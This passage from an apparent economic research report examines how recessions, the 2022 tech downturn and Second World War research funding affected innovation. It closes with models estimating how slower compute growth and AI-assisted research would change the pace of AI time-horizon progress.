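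Barlevy doubts that credit fully explains why research slows in recessions. He found that research growth dipped even more in recessions at American public companies with at least $50 million in cash or a net worth of at least $150 million than at other companies. He blames competition. An invention earns the most before rivals copy it or improve on it, so a company wants that short period to fall in a boom. It could do the research during the recession and launch later, but inventors tend to patent their ideas soon after they have them, and a patent shows rivals how the idea works.

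The two explanations may be right about different companies. But Barlevy's test is not decisive, because a company with plenty of cash may still hoard it when it doesn't know how long a recession will last.

Newer work suggests the problem is smaller than it once looked. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, measured how closely American investment has followed the economy's ups and downs since 1950. The correlation was 0.73 for equipment and buildings but only 0.45 for research and development (1 would mean that the two always moved together). Research rose as a share of private output in several recessions, including those of 2008 and 2020. But the share can rise even when research falls, as it would if output dropped by 4% and research by 2%.

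Crouzet and Eberly's explanation is that uncertainty affects research differently from construction. A company that is unsure about the price of steel can postpone a factory and watch the price. A company that is unsure whether a drug works learns nothing by waiting, because it has to run the trial to find out. They used a model in which a company doesn't know how much a project will cost to finish and can abandon it at any time. In the simplest version, which ignores interest and assumes that only doing the work resolves the uncertainty, the company should carry on as long as the expected remaining cost is below

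C* = (1 + σ²/2) × V

where V is the value of the finished project and σ measures the uncertainty about its cost. With no uncertainty, the company would spend up to $10 million on a project worth $10 million. If σ is 0.4 the limit rises to $10.8 million, and if σ is 0.8 it rises to $13.2 million. The company benefits from every good surprise and can quit after a bad one, so more uncertainty makes the project more attractive.

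AI development involves investment in both research and physical infrastructure. Researchers can learn whether a new training method works only by trying it, but they do so in data centres, and recessions hit investment in buildings and equipment hardest. The mild fall in research spending in past recessions therefore probably understates the risk to AI today.

### Start-ups with venture capital

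*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) found that venture capital funds respond to recessions, even though they usually last ten years and invest in private companies, and so could in principle ignore them. The economists examined 2.68 million patents granted to American companies from 1976 to 2017. They counted a patent as venture-backed if the company applied for it between its first and last rounds of venture funding, and they compared applications made during recessions with those made at other times.

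Venture-backed companies filed about 3.6% of the patents. In recessions their share was 5.6% lower, at roughly 3.4%, even after Howell and colleagues allowed for the smaller amount of venture capital available. Other companies also tend to innovate less in recessions, so venture-backed companies' patenting probably fell by more than their share did.

The quality of the patents fell too. By definition, 1% of all patents are among the 1% that later patents cite most. A venture-backed patent was much more likely than average to be in that group, but its advantage shrank in recessions. The same happened with measures of originality (how many different fields a patent drew on) and of closeness to science (how many academic papers it cited):

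| Chance of a venture-backed patent being in the top 1%, compared with other patents | Normal times | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| Citations, early-stage companies only | 3 times | 2 times |
| Originality | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Closeness to science | 2 times | 1.6 times |

Early-stage companies, which had received only their first rounds of funding, accounted for the decline. The patents of late-stage companies were as good in recessions as at other times.

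Investors seem to have caused much of this by choosing different companies. When Howell and colleagues followed the same companies through booms and recessions, the companies' patents did not get worse. Patent quality also held up at companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession. But the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while late-stage deals hardly changed. Investors were keeping their money for companies they had already backed, and the new ones they chose were less adventurous.

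They watched this happen during the pandemic. Their VoxEU column reported that in the two months from 4 March 2020, the number of early-stage deals each week was nearly 38% lower than in the previous four months, while later-stage deals held up much better. Their revised paper puts the fall at 34%, from 114 deals a week to 75. Across 139 industries, the fall in early-stage deals had almost no relationship to the fall in share prices. If investors had been reacting to weaker demand, they should have cut back most in the industries that the pandemic hurt most, such as travel. Lockdowns also made it harder to meet founders, which might explain some of the drop in 2020 but can't explain the drops in earlier recessions.

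A later version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (2020), found that the effect on the most innovative patents came from early-stage companies in start-up hubs. Many AI start-ups are in one of these hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic are long past the early stage, so they are probably less exposed. Patents are a rough guide to AI progress, though, because developers publish many of their best ideas or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

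### The financial crisis and the 2012 breakthrough

The current AI boom began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a competition to identify the objects in photographs. The correct label was among its five best guesses 85% of the time, 10 percentage points better than the previous year's winner. AlexNet combined neural networks with a huge collection of labelled photographs and fast, cheap chips. Much of the work on all three took place during or soon after the recession of 2007–09, and each had different funders.

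Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto supplied the neural network. Hinton had relied for years on CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, and NSERC, the Canadian government's science and engineering research council, which supported his work when few others would, according to CIFAR (2024). A programme he founded at CIFAR in 2004 brought him together with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the few other prominent researchers who still believed in neural networks. In July 2012 the team behind AlexNet and two colleagues published record results on the same photographs. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) lists NSERC, Google and Microsoft Research as funders. None of these funders had to raise new money from investors during the crisis.

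The chips came from Nvidia, which made graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which is what training a neural network requires. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for other work. Investors disliked the expense, and Nvidia's shares had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Nvidia kept paying for CUDA even as downloads declined for three years after 2009. This may be the closest the crisis came to delaying modern AI, because Nvidia's directors worried that the low share price would attract a hostile buyer, who might well have cancelled a costly product with few users.

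Hinton's group at Toronto got its first Nvidia GPUs in 2009, the year the recession ended. DiMarco, who ran the department's computing, recalls in *Research Computing at Computer Science Toronto and the Rise of AI* (2023) that the server version cost many thousands of dollars, so the department bought gaming cards instead. The cards made the group's machine learning work about 30 times faster. The compute used in AI training had been doubling every 20 months, and at that pace a 30-fold increase would have taken about eight years. The group also used GPUs to produce a breakthrough in speech recognition in 2009.

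Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, created ImageNet, a collection of photographs. She and a student calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label millions of images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to about two years, but Li's laboratory nearly ran out of money. In *Large-Scale Visual Recognition Powered by Big Data and Big Crowd*, Li (2013) showed that by 2011 ImageNet had 14 million images and had employed more than 50,000 online workers. She plotted its growth beside a Gallup measure of the American economic outlook. High unemployment might have made workers easier to find, but they came from many countries, and there is no direct evidence that the recession helped.

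Government stimulus probably made little difference to AlexNet. The American stimulus law of 2009 gave the National Science Foundation $3 billion on top of its usual $6.9 billion (*Canadian scientists protest budget cuts*, Physics Today, 2009). Some of this went to computer vision, including a grant for a project on searching for images online (Grantome). Li won an early-career award from the foundation in July 2009, but she had already published the first version of ImageNet.

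AlexNet came from Canada, where scientists were protesting against cuts. The university teachers' association CAUT complained that the 2009 budget set aside $2 billion for university buildings and equipment while taking $148 million from the research councils over three years. In Research Money's *Details of strategic review reveal extent of cuts to agency research budgets*, the president of NSERC, one of the councils, disputed the gloomy picture and said that its budget was steady at about $1 billion, up from $850 million in 2006. Hinton's group thus made its breakthrough while public research funding was roughly flat.

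It also needed very little money. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia gaming cards, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). The cards sold for about $500 each when new. Even if Toronto had lost its funding, somebody else would probably have done something similar before long. In 2011 a Swiss laboratory had already won four smaller image-recognition contests with a neural network trained on GPUs.

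### The pandemic and the chip shortage

The 2020 recession was severe, but the NBER dates it only from February to April. Nvidia's shares fell by more than a third in about a month, but ended the year at more than double their price at the start. Central banks cut interest rates, governments spent heavily, and people stuck at home used more online services, so the companies that paid for most AI research soon had more money than before.

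AI investment kept growing. According to Stanford University's annual AI Index report, private investment in AI rose 9.3% in 2020, though the number of newly funded companies fell for the third year in a row. This resembles the pattern Howell and colleagues found, but the decline began two years before the pandemic. Nvidia's revenue from data centres rose from $3.0 billion in the year to January 2020 to $6.7 billion the next year and $10.6 billion the year after. Part of the first increase came from its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment.

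These sales grew during a worldwide chip shortage that stopped car factories and made games consoles hard to find. AI chips were a small part of world production and their buyers would pay high prices, so manufacturers had good reason to keep making them. University researchers who used gaming cards, as Hinton's students had, were probably hurt more by the shortage, because gamers and cryptocurrency miners were bidding up the cards' price.

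OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with more than 100 times as many adjustable weights as its predecessor, in May 2020. OpenAI must have done most of the work before the lockdowns, so later models are a better test of whether the pandemic slowed progress. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and training Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. That is roughly threefold growth a year, compared with the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for notable systems since 2010. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, using about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations by Epoch AI's estimate, and growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more than sixfold a year. With so few very large models, the measured growth rate depends more on which model is chosen as the end point than on any effect of the pandemic.

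### The technology downturn of 2022

The United States had no official recession in 2022, but interest rates rose quickly and technology shares fell. Nvidia's shares had lost about 60% of their value by October and ended the year down by half. According to the AI Index, private investment in AI fell 26.7% to $91.9 billion, its first annual fall in a decade. Meta cut 11,000 jobs, about 13% of its staff, on 9 November, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

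Nvidia's share price was a poor guide to demand for AI chips. Its gaming revenue fell 27% in the year to January 2023, while its data-centre revenue rose 41% to $15.0 billion. Technology companies also kept investing in AI while they made cuts elsewhere. Meta's capital expenditure rose from about $19 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2022, although not all of it was for AI. In January 2023 Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts and, a few days later, a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

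ChatGPT's release during the downturn is only weak evidence that AI progress continued despite it. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, before most of the fall in share prices, and Microsoft had first invested $1 billion in the company in 2019. Progress over the whole period is better evidence. METR originally estimated the time horizon at about 9 seconds for GPT-3 and about 5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The time horizon therefore doubled roughly every seven months, the same as METR's average for 2019 to 2025. The estimates for such early models are rough, but they don't suggest that the pandemic or the downturn slowed progress.

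The 2022 downturn may have been too short to slow AI progress, because ChatGPT brought investors back within months. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled the following year, to $47.5 billion. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, AI start-ups might have had to survive a much longer shortage of money.

### When AI was a small expense

The computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $5 million, according to outside estimates. That was less than 0.01% of the roughly $60 billion in cash that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, generated from its operations in the year to June 2020. Salaries and failed experiments made the full cost of GPT-3 higher, but even 20 times as much would have been a minor expense for Microsoft. Companies this rich could lose half their market value without needing to cut spending on AI.

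Their construction spending has since outgrown their profits. In 2022 Meta could lay off thousands of people and still buy more servers, but a company that had to save tens of billions of dollars today would find it hard to do so without buying fewer chips.

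## The Second World War

Recessions usually reduce research funding, but a major war can greatly increase it. During the Second World War, the American government spent at least ten times as much on research as it had before. The war sped up a few technologies that the military wanted, including radar, penicillin and electronic computers, but held back many others. American manufacturing was probably less productive just after the war than just before it.

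### How the United States organised wartime research

In June 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for civilian scientists to work on military problems. Roosevelt approved a research committee and a year later expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) puts the OSRD's budget at $6.2 million in its first year and $142.5 million in its third. The office spent $536 million in all, or more than $9 billion in 2022 money.

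Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's own scientists, the armed forces or Allied governments. A group of specialists turned each idea into a plan with a cost, a duration and a list of possible contractors. A committee voted on the plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests on the spot. For medical research, laboratories sent their own proposals and outside experts graded them. Bush first required that a project help win the current war, so he gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets, which he thought would matter only in later wars.

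OSRD had universities and companies do most of the research, a radical step when the government funded very little outside research except in agriculture. Its contracts set a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. A contract might last only six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Most contractors started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract.

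Patents caused more trouble, because OSRD at first wanted to decide who would own each invention, and several companies refused to sign. It then let many contractors keep their patents in exchange for a free licence for military use. It kept control of the patents where it had paid for much of the equipment and staff, as it had for radar. OSRD also put speed ahead of spreading the money fairly, and ten states received 90% of it.

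### Radar, penicillin and nuclear fission

Radar locates ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. In autumn 1940 a British delegation brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device whose powerful, short radio waves made radar much more precise. Researchers at a new MIT laboratory started work that November, months before MIT had a final contract, and by January they were testing radar sets on the roof. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff and worked on more than 100 radar systems.

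Penicillin had also come from Britain. A team at Oxford had purified it but could not make enough to test on people, and British drug companies were too busy with the war to help. OSRD funded attempts to make a synthetic version and persuaded American companies to work on growing the natural mould in bulk. In 1942 these companies made about 40 million units a month, enough to treat about 40 patients. By June 1945 they were making nearly 650 billion a month, enough for about 650,000. The War Production Board, a separate agency, did most to get large factories built. The synthetic programme failed, and it may have slowed the production of natural penicillin, because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make worthless.

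OSRD spent about $19 million on nuclear fission. Nobody knew which of five methods would produce enough material for a bomb, so OSRD funded them all. The scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five before proving any of them. In December 1942 OSRD's researchers in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, but their reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The army took over OSRD's research in May 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project.

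In all three cases, scientists had made the main discoveries before OSRD existed. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior OSRD official, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. The malaria programme supports his view. OSRD's researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds, but the drug that protected the troops was atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. The programme also produced chloroquine, a much better drug, but it arrived too late. OSRD is therefore good evidence that a rich government can quickly turn known science into working technology, but much weaker evidence that it can produce new discoveries on demand.

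### Effects on later invention

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced what happened after OSRD closed. They identified 3,137 patented inventions that it had funded and grouped American patents by county and technology, so that communications patents from Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT, formed one group. They calculated the share of each group's 1941–48 patents that OSRD had funded, then compared the groups' annual patent counts from 1930 to 1970.

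Groups with more and less OSRD funding had followed similar trends before 1940. Patenting in the heavily funded groups rose sharply during the war, fell afterwards and then grew rapidly in the 1950s. By 1970 these groups were producing 40–50% more patents a year than groups with no OSRD funding. Among the groups that got some funding, a doubling of the share of wartime patents funded by OSRD, such as from 10% to 20%, was associated with about 30% more patents in 1970.

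Middlesex County was an extreme case. OSRD funded 45.5% of the county's communications patents in 1941–48. Annual communications patents there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD chose projects for their immediate military use, with little thought for what civilians would later buy, and so was not just picking fields that were about to boom anyway. OSRD funded so much electronics that a nationwide boom in the field could still produce a similar pattern. This explanation is less likely because the effect also appears when they compare electrical and electronics groups only with one another.

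Gross and Sampat think the wartime projects gave some places a head start in skills and contacts, which then attracted other companies. The gains did not depend on inventions that built directly on OSRD's patents, or on the companies that had worked for it. They were about as large in places that received little government research money during the Cold War as in places that received a lot. Nearly all the gains were in the 5% of counties that had been most inventive in the 1930s, so the money mostly added to existing strengths.

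Counties where OSRD had funded patents relevant to a particular electrical industry also had roughly 90% more jobs in that industry in 1980 than other counties did. But Gross and Sampat had no employment figures from before the war, so part of this gap may have existed already.

Some of these places gained at the expense of others, because companies moved their research there. Gross and Sampat looked for a national effect by comparing the United States with Britain and France. After the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50% more than patenting abroad, even after allowing for differences between the countries in fields that OSRD had not funded. This is good evidence that the war changed the direction of American invention, but weaker evidence that it increased the total, because some of the effort may have come from other fields.

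### Why manufacturing became less productive

Alexander Field thinks the 1930s were unusually good years for American technology and argues that the war interrupted this progress. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he estimates that multifactor productivity in manufacturing grew by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941 and then fell by 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948. He chose 1941 and 1948 because factories were making mostly civilian goods in both years.

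The calculation is the same as the one for the Depression. By Field's figures, manufacturing output grew by 1.98% a year and hours of labour by 1.94%. Capital grew by 6.75% a year, including the factories that the government built:

1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 6.75) = −1.40

The result depends heavily on those government factories. In earlier work Field counted only private capital and found a decline of 0.55% a year. Much of the larger decline therefore comes from investment in plants and tools that had little use in peacetime, not from a loss of engineering knowledge. Output per hour of labour is better evidence of a slowdown, because it doesn't depend on how the factories are counted. It had grown by 3.22% a year before the war and hardly grew at all between 1941 and 1948.

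*The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) reports a much steeper fall of 5.1% a year during the war, from 1941 to 1945. This figure is less reliable because the government was buying new products that had no market price. A B-29 bomber, for example, cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was also worth three times as much, productivity in bomber-making was unchanged, but if it was worth only twice as much, productivity had fallen by a third.

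Field's main explanation is that the war forced factories to make an unusual mix of products for a few years. Transport equipment other than cars, such as ships and aircraft, made up 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7% in 1944 and 2.7% in 1948. Workers became much faster at building particular bombers and cargo ships, but the country then stopped making them. Engineers had also designed nearly all the aircraft before the United States entered the war, so the huge production runs owed more to pre-war engineering than to wartime invention.

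Shortages made factories less efficient too. Companies hoarded materials, and production stopped and started as supplies ran out. Much civilian work also stopped. The government banned the production of cars in February 1942 and of television sets that April, and neither resumed until 1945. Car companies did no design work on new models for 30 months. Television had reached the American market in 1939, and Field thinks the war delayed its spread by at least six years.

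Whether productivity growth slowed across the whole economy is less certain. The lowest estimates for the two periods come from Field's 2011 book, as reported in a Hoover Institution review. His later estimates use a newer measure of output, and the last one also adjusts for the high unemployment that remained in 1941:

| Method | Growth a year, 1929–41 | Growth a year, 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Older measure of output | 2.3% | 1.29% |
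| Newer measure of output | 2.80% | 2.63% |
| Newer measure, adjusted for unemployment | 3.29% | 1.80% |

All three methods show a slowdown, but with the newer measure of output the slowdown is very small unless Field also adjusts for unemployment. Robert Gordon, who believes that companies continued to use what they learned in the war after it ended, still disagrees with Field. There is a fairly strong case that the war held back manufacturing, and a weaker one that it held back the whole economy.

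### How a war can speed up some technologies and slow the rest

Gross and Sampat's findings are compatible with Field's, because they measured invention in the fields that OSRD favoured and he measured average productivity across all of manufacturing. Suppose the favoured fields make up 5% of industry, and a war raises their productivity growth from 3% to 10% a year while cutting growth in the rest of industry from 3% to 1%. Average growth then falls to about 1.5% (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1), even though the favoured fields are improving more than three times as fast as before. OSRD was also tiny compared with war production, with a total budget equal to about 1% of the $45 billion that the United States spent on military aircraft.

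The two studies also cover different years, since patents in the favoured places began to grow quickly in the 1950s, after Field's comparison ends. But manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.49% a year from 1949 to 1973, less than half the rate of 1929–41, so the later gains were not large enough to restore that earlier rate.

A war could likewise speed up AI while making the rest of the economy less productive, if the government favoured AI and could get developers what they needed.

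### Electronic computers

The US Army needed firing tables, which told gunners how to aim at a given distance. Large groups of women worked them out with desk calculators. In 1943 the army hired the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, an electronic machine that would calculate the tables far faster. According to the U.S. Army's *ENIAC*, the first agreement was for $61,700, but the total reached $486,804. That was less than a thousandth of OSRD's spending.

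ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second (Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 9th*) and was up to 1,000 times faster than earlier machines with moving parts (EBSCO). It used 18,000 vacuum tubes, glass devices that could switch a current on and off very quickly but often burned out. Many engineers, including some of OSRD's own computing experts, doubted that a machine with so many tubes would run for long without a failure, so ENIAC might not have been built if OSRD had been the only wartime funder. A private company would probably have been even more cautious.

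Engineers were still assembling ENIAC, the army's computer, in autumn 1945, after the war had ended. Its first big job was a two-month calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The war contributed mainly to peacetime computing. Engineers also adapted radar components to make memories for the first computers that could store their own programs.

But the war also interrupted earlier work. At Iowa State College, John Atanasoff and his student Clifford Berry had built a small electronic machine for solving equations. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two main designers, saw the machine there in 1941. Atanasoff and Berry abandoned it in 1942, when Atanasoff left to do research for the navy. Electronic computing had therefore begun without military money, but the war probably brought large, general-purpose machines forward by several years.

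In Britain, a team led by Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, built Colossus, an electronic machine that worked before ENIAC did and helped to break German ciphers from early 1944. Britain had ten by the end of the war. The government then had most of them dismantled and kept the project secret until the 1970s, so Flowers could not use his success to win support for new machines. Secrecy probably hurt his career more than it hurt computing, because people who knew about Colossus carried on in the field. For example, Max Newman, who had led the codebreaking section that used it, founded a computing laboratory at Manchester, where engineers ran the first program stored in an electronic memory in 1948.

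The Americans were much more open about ENIAC after the war. The university taught a course on computer design in the summer of 1946, and Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge attended part of it. He had a stored-program computer working by 1949.

In 1941 the engineer Konrad Zuse finished the Z3 in Berlin, the first working computer that was both programmable and fully automatic. It used telephone relays, which are switches with moving parts, and took nearly a second to do one addition. Zuse's friend Helmut Schreyer proposed an electronic version with about 2,000 vacuum tubes. By Zuse and Schreyer's account, the military authorities turned it down because it would take about two years to build, and they expected to have won the war by then.

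An air raid destroyed the Z3 in December 1943. Zuse moved its nearly finished successor, the Z4, out of Berlin in early 1945 and hid it in a village in the Alps. It did not go into regular use until 1950, at a university in Zurich. He also designed one of the first programming languages during these years but did not publish a full description until 1972. Zuse got some official money, and the authorities released him from the army to work for an aircraft company. But he never had anything like the budget of ENIAC, the American machine that by 1946 was several thousand times faster than the Z3.

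### What made the acceleration possible

Enemy bombers could reach almost no American factories or laboratories. Britain had the magnetron and penicillin first but lacked the spare capacity to develop them alone. American industry could also replace some lost supplies. After Japan cut off most natural rubber, American output of synthetic rubber rose more than thirtyfold between 1942 and 1945. AI developers would find it much harder to replace advanced chips if a war stopped deliveries from Taiwan.

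OSRD also had the scientists it needed. By October 1941 its projects had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists, and it had an office to help keep researchers out of the draft. In the First World War, the United States had drawn many scientists out of their laboratories. But the scientists working for OSRD had less time for other research, which is one of Field's reasons for thinking that civilian technology suffered.

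The American government wanted the technology and paid whatever it cost. German officials missed the chance to develop electronic computers largely because they expected a short war. A government today would be less likely to overlook AI, but it might want systems for a narrow military purpose, and work on those would not necessarily improve the best general-purpose systems.

Gross and Sampat warn against assuming that OSRD's results would be repeated today. Research is now much larger, better organised and more international, and knowledge may spread more easily between places. Governments have since often tried and failed to create new technology centres. OSRD also worked mainly for the armed forces, which could tell it what they needed and then buy the results, whereas most new technology has to suit many customers.

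In 1940 the government funded so little research that Bush could multiply the total within a few years. A wartime government today would struggle to increase AI spending by nearly as large a proportion, because the largest cloud companies were expected to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, about 100 times OSRD's entire budget in today's money. It could more easily take over chips and researchers that companies already had, which would speed up military projects partly at the expense of other AI research.

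## How much a cut in compute growth would slow AI

None of the historical cases shows how much progress is lost when funding falls by a given amount. Researchers can estimate this for AI because they have several years of records on both compute and time horizons. According to one model based on those records, AI would improve half as fast if compute grew half as fast. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller at the moment because AI systems now do part of the research, although they need chips for that too.

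### A model of compute and progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm is twice as efficient, the same chips do the work of twice as many.

The other assumption is that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. In symbols, if A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments,

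growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If E stayed the same, progress would get slower and slower as A rose. If E keeps growing, the two effects eventually balance, and A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's compute, which gives

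growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Suppose that λ equals β and γ is one half. If compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms also become four times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 16-fold. The horizon grows by the square root of that, or fourfold, which means it doubles every six months. If the growth rate of compute halves, from two doublings a year to one, algorithmic efficiency also doubles each year, effective compute grows fourfold, and the horizon takes a year to double. Slower compute growth slows progress by limiting both the size of training runs and the number of experiments researchers can run.

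A forecast doesn't require separate values for λ, β and γ. OpenAI's compute and the time horizons of its models both grew at steady rates from 2018 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues could apply the ratio of those rates to the future. But any two steady growth rates have a constant ratio. The number of AI researchers also grew in those years, so we can't tell from these records alone whether more compute caused the longer time horizons.

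### Testing the model

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each company trained the models in its family with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the theoretical model is right, plotting time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

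A single slope roughly fit the 30 data points, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

This is reasonable support for the link between training compute and time horizon, though most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. It doesn't test the more doubtful link between experiments and better algorithms, because the algorithms within each family were the same.

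The forecast assumes no crash or recession. It uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, under which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 if compute had stayed on its old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

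The forecast used the spending OpenAI was planning in 2025 and a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but the horizon has since grown faster than that. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours among public models. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from about an hour in March 2025, it would have reached only about seven hours by then. This comparison is rough because METR has since added longer tasks.

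### From 27 hours to a month

Going from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would take about 9.5 months, until September 2027. If compute grew half as fast and the proportional model held, each doubling would take 7.2 months and the total would be about 19 months, until mid-2028, a delay of nine or ten months. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the same slowdown would increase the time from 22 months to 45.

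Even the slower path reaches a one-month horizon before 2029, the date Whitfill and colleagues gave assuming no slowdown. The past year's change in the trend has therefore mattered more than halving compute growth would.

These dates apply only to METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, a system with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks still could not do most month-long jobs, and any delay in reaching that ability would last longer.

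### Why flat spending still adds chips

The growth rate of compute could halve without any fall in chip sales. Suppose developers have 100 chips and buy another 100 every year. Their stock grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third, even though sales stay the same.

The effect is stronger when the stock has been growing quickly. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, buyers add 160 units of capacity during the year for every 100 that existed at the start. The table shows how capacity would then grow if buyers kept adding 160 units a year or cut back to 80, assuming no chips wore out.

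| Year | Stock if buyers add 160 | Growth | Stock if buyers add 80 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 62% | 340 | 31% |
| 2 | 580 | 38% | 420 | 24% |
| 3 | 740 | 28% | 500 | 19% |

Compute growth of 62% is almost half of 2.6-fold growth when both are measured in doublings (0.69 a year against 1.38). If chip purchases merely stopped rising, compute growth would therefore slow as much as in the worked example, and it would keep falling in later years. Under the proportional model, the one-month horizon would then take about 22 months to reach. If purchases fell by half, it would take 44 months, more than four times as long as on the current trend.

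These delays are probably too long. Chips improve, so the same money buys more compute each year. If each dollar bought 40% more every year, the stock of compute would grow by 86% in the first year and 65% in the second, even with flat spending. The leading developers could also get a larger share of the world's chips, for example by renting capacity that failing companies no longer needed. And as Benjamin Todd pointed out, past spending has locked in much of the coming growth, so the first year in the table might not begin until one or two years after a crash.

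### AI that does AI research

In the proportional model, progress speeds up only if compute growth does. But progress at Anthropic recently sped up without faster growth in compute, and METR attributed the speed-up mostly to AI's help with research. Anthropic's own index of test results showed a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, Infobae reported. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

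Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks the finding rules out some economists' view that a shortage of compute would stop extra research labour from helping much (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). But he also thinks compute could still become the main limit later, and that some better algorithms may become apparent only in very large training runs.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw no major obstacle, in compute or anything else, to another 12 months of progress, but said it was not confident about that.

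Whitfill and colleagues sketched a version of their model that has room for research labour. Algorithms then improve with a weighted mix of the two inputs:

growth in A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth in experimental compute + α × growth in research labour]

If α is one half, as in the earlier example, and AI agents make research labour grow by four doublings a year while compute grows by two, then algorithms improve by three doublings a year, effective compute by five and the horizon by two and a half. If compute growth halves and labour growth doesn't change, the horizon still grows by 1.75 doublings a year, or 70% of its former rate. Using METR's figures, the horizon would then reach one month in about 13.5 months, compared with 9.5 without the cut and 19 with the cut in the simpler model.

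But the agents also run on chips. If the cut reduced the growth of research labour from four doublings to three, progress would fall to 60% of its former rate and reaching the milestone would take nearly 16 months. The values of α and of labour growth are invented, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. They suggest that AI research labour can partly offset a cut in compute.

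When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If researchers judge this well, a laboratory with agents and 30% less compute might be about as productive as one with all its compute and no agents. The agents are also improving quickly, with their estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rising from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

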